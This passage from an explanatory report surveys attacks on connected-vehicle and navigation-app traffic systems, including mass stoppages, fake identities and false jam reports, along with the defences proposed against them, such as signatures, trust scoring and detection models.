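Stopping fewer cars could still seriously disrupt local traffic. In simulations where 2,500 cars stopped, over 95% of Manhattan's streets stayed open, but in one run over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were blocked. The accidental stoppage in Wuhan was far smaller.

The model assumes that the attacker can stop every chosen car at the same moment and that nobody moves them afterwards. It also leaves out the queues that build up behind stopped cars, though the researchers' separate traffic simulations showed that these queues slow city traffic even well below the threshold.

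One proposed remedy is to divide connected cars among separate communication networks. If 20 networks each served 5% of the cars, hacking one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city. Cars on different networks could still exchange traffic reports, as long as a report couldn't give its sender control over the receiving car.

### Signatures and identities

A V2V message normally carries a digital signature backed by a certificate from a recognised authority, so receivers can reject messages from outsiders and messages altered in transit. Timestamps and sequence numbers are the main protection against an attacker who records a genuine message and resends it later, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026).

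A signature shows only who sent a message, so an owner who tampers with a car's speed data, or a hacker who controls its software, can still send false data with a valid signature.

Certificates also limit how many identities a vehicle can have. *CATS* (2025) describes systems in which a central authority assigns these identities and lets vehicles use pseudonyms to protect their privacy. Even a fleet that chooses routes without a central controller would then need a central body to admit vehicles. An attacker may still obtain extra identities by copying another car's credentials, or by using a cancelled certificate before every vehicle has received the cancellation notice.

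Other methods try to identify fake cars by their behaviour. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, compare the GPS tracks of vehicles and report detecting 99% of fake identities in areas with little traffic. They point out that earlier methods often flagged honest vehicles whose tracks overlapped with fake ones. Cars in a real jam follow almost the same path at the same speed, so a detector that is too strict could discard the congestion reports that drivers most need.

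### Checking what a report claims

A car can use its cameras and other sensors to check whether a neighbour is where it claims to be. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) warns that an attacker might blind or deceive those sensors at the same time. A more basic problem for rerouting is that the sensors can't see a jam several kilometres away.

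Checks based on radio signals have a similar limit. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) tests whether a sender's claimed position fits the distance suggested by the strength of its signal. This works only for messages that arrive directly, because a relayed report comes without the original sender's signal. Rerouting depends heavily on relayed reports, so the check would not cover many of the messages that matter most.

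A vehicle can also wait for several others to confirm a report before acting on it, a defence recommended in *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025). But one attacker with several identities can supply the confirmations, and on a quiet road there may be no honest vehicle to contradict them.

Honest vehicles also make mistakes. In the simulations for *IPEK* (2026), which scores each vehicle's trustworthiness, vehicles are more likely to misjudge more distant events. A system that penalised every error would soon classify honest vehicles as untrustworthy. A version of the signal-strength check with penalties was rejected for this reason.

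### Limiting the effect of one report

A fleet can also cap how much any one sender changes a road's estimated travel time. Suppose the direct road normally takes 5 minutes and the detour takes 9, and each sender can add at most 1 minute to the estimate for the direct road. Vehicles then take the detour only after five senders have reported a jam. An attacker can still divert them by reporting a jam under five fake identities.

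The cap also slows the response to real jams. If one connected vehicle a minute reports from the direct road, the fleet needs about five minutes to react, however bad the jam is. If the detour takes only half a minute longer than the direct road, a single false report is still enough to reroute the fleet.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka tried to detect attacks on the whole network instead. They trained an attacker and a detector against each other so that the detector would learn to recognise an attacker that adapts. On three simulated networks, it did 4%, 34% and 14% better than the best alternative defence. The paper is inconsistent about how much extra travel time remained. In the model, a correct alarm ends the attack completely, which in practice would mean falling back on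 past averages and trusted road sensors. The detector also needs travel times from every road, so it would suit a navigation company better than a single car.

### Recent V2V tests and older weaknesses

Recent vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) tests provide little evidence about rerouting. In *Evaluating the impact of adversarial traffic patterns on vanet communication* (2026), a third of the simulated vehicles sent false reports about roads and congestion, but the researchers programmed the normal vehicles to ignore them, so the test can't show how many would have changed route. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) presents a simulation framework that traces how false messages affect the movements of the vehicles that receive them. It covers ghost vehicles and false identities, but concentrates on safety functions such as braking. A similar test for rerouting would have to follow a false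 jam report through several relays and count the vehicles that changed route.

Among the older weaknesses, privacy has had the clearest fix. Wang and colleagues had also found that virtual cars could follow individual Waze users throughout the day. After they informed Google, a Waze update in April 2016 cut the location data a typical user sent by a factor of nearly ten and hid where trips began and ended. Users could still be tracked while driving with the app, and people could still create virtual cars.

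Google's response to Weckert was less definite. A spokesperson joked that the company hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon", and Benson's *Google is mulling what to do* reports that it wouldn't say whether it planned any changes. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, Google told Weckert it was working to distinguish signals from different vehicles, including handcarts. Ka and Ukkusuri report that two years after the stunt, Eryonucu and Papadimitratos showed that fake devices could still manipulate Google Maps.
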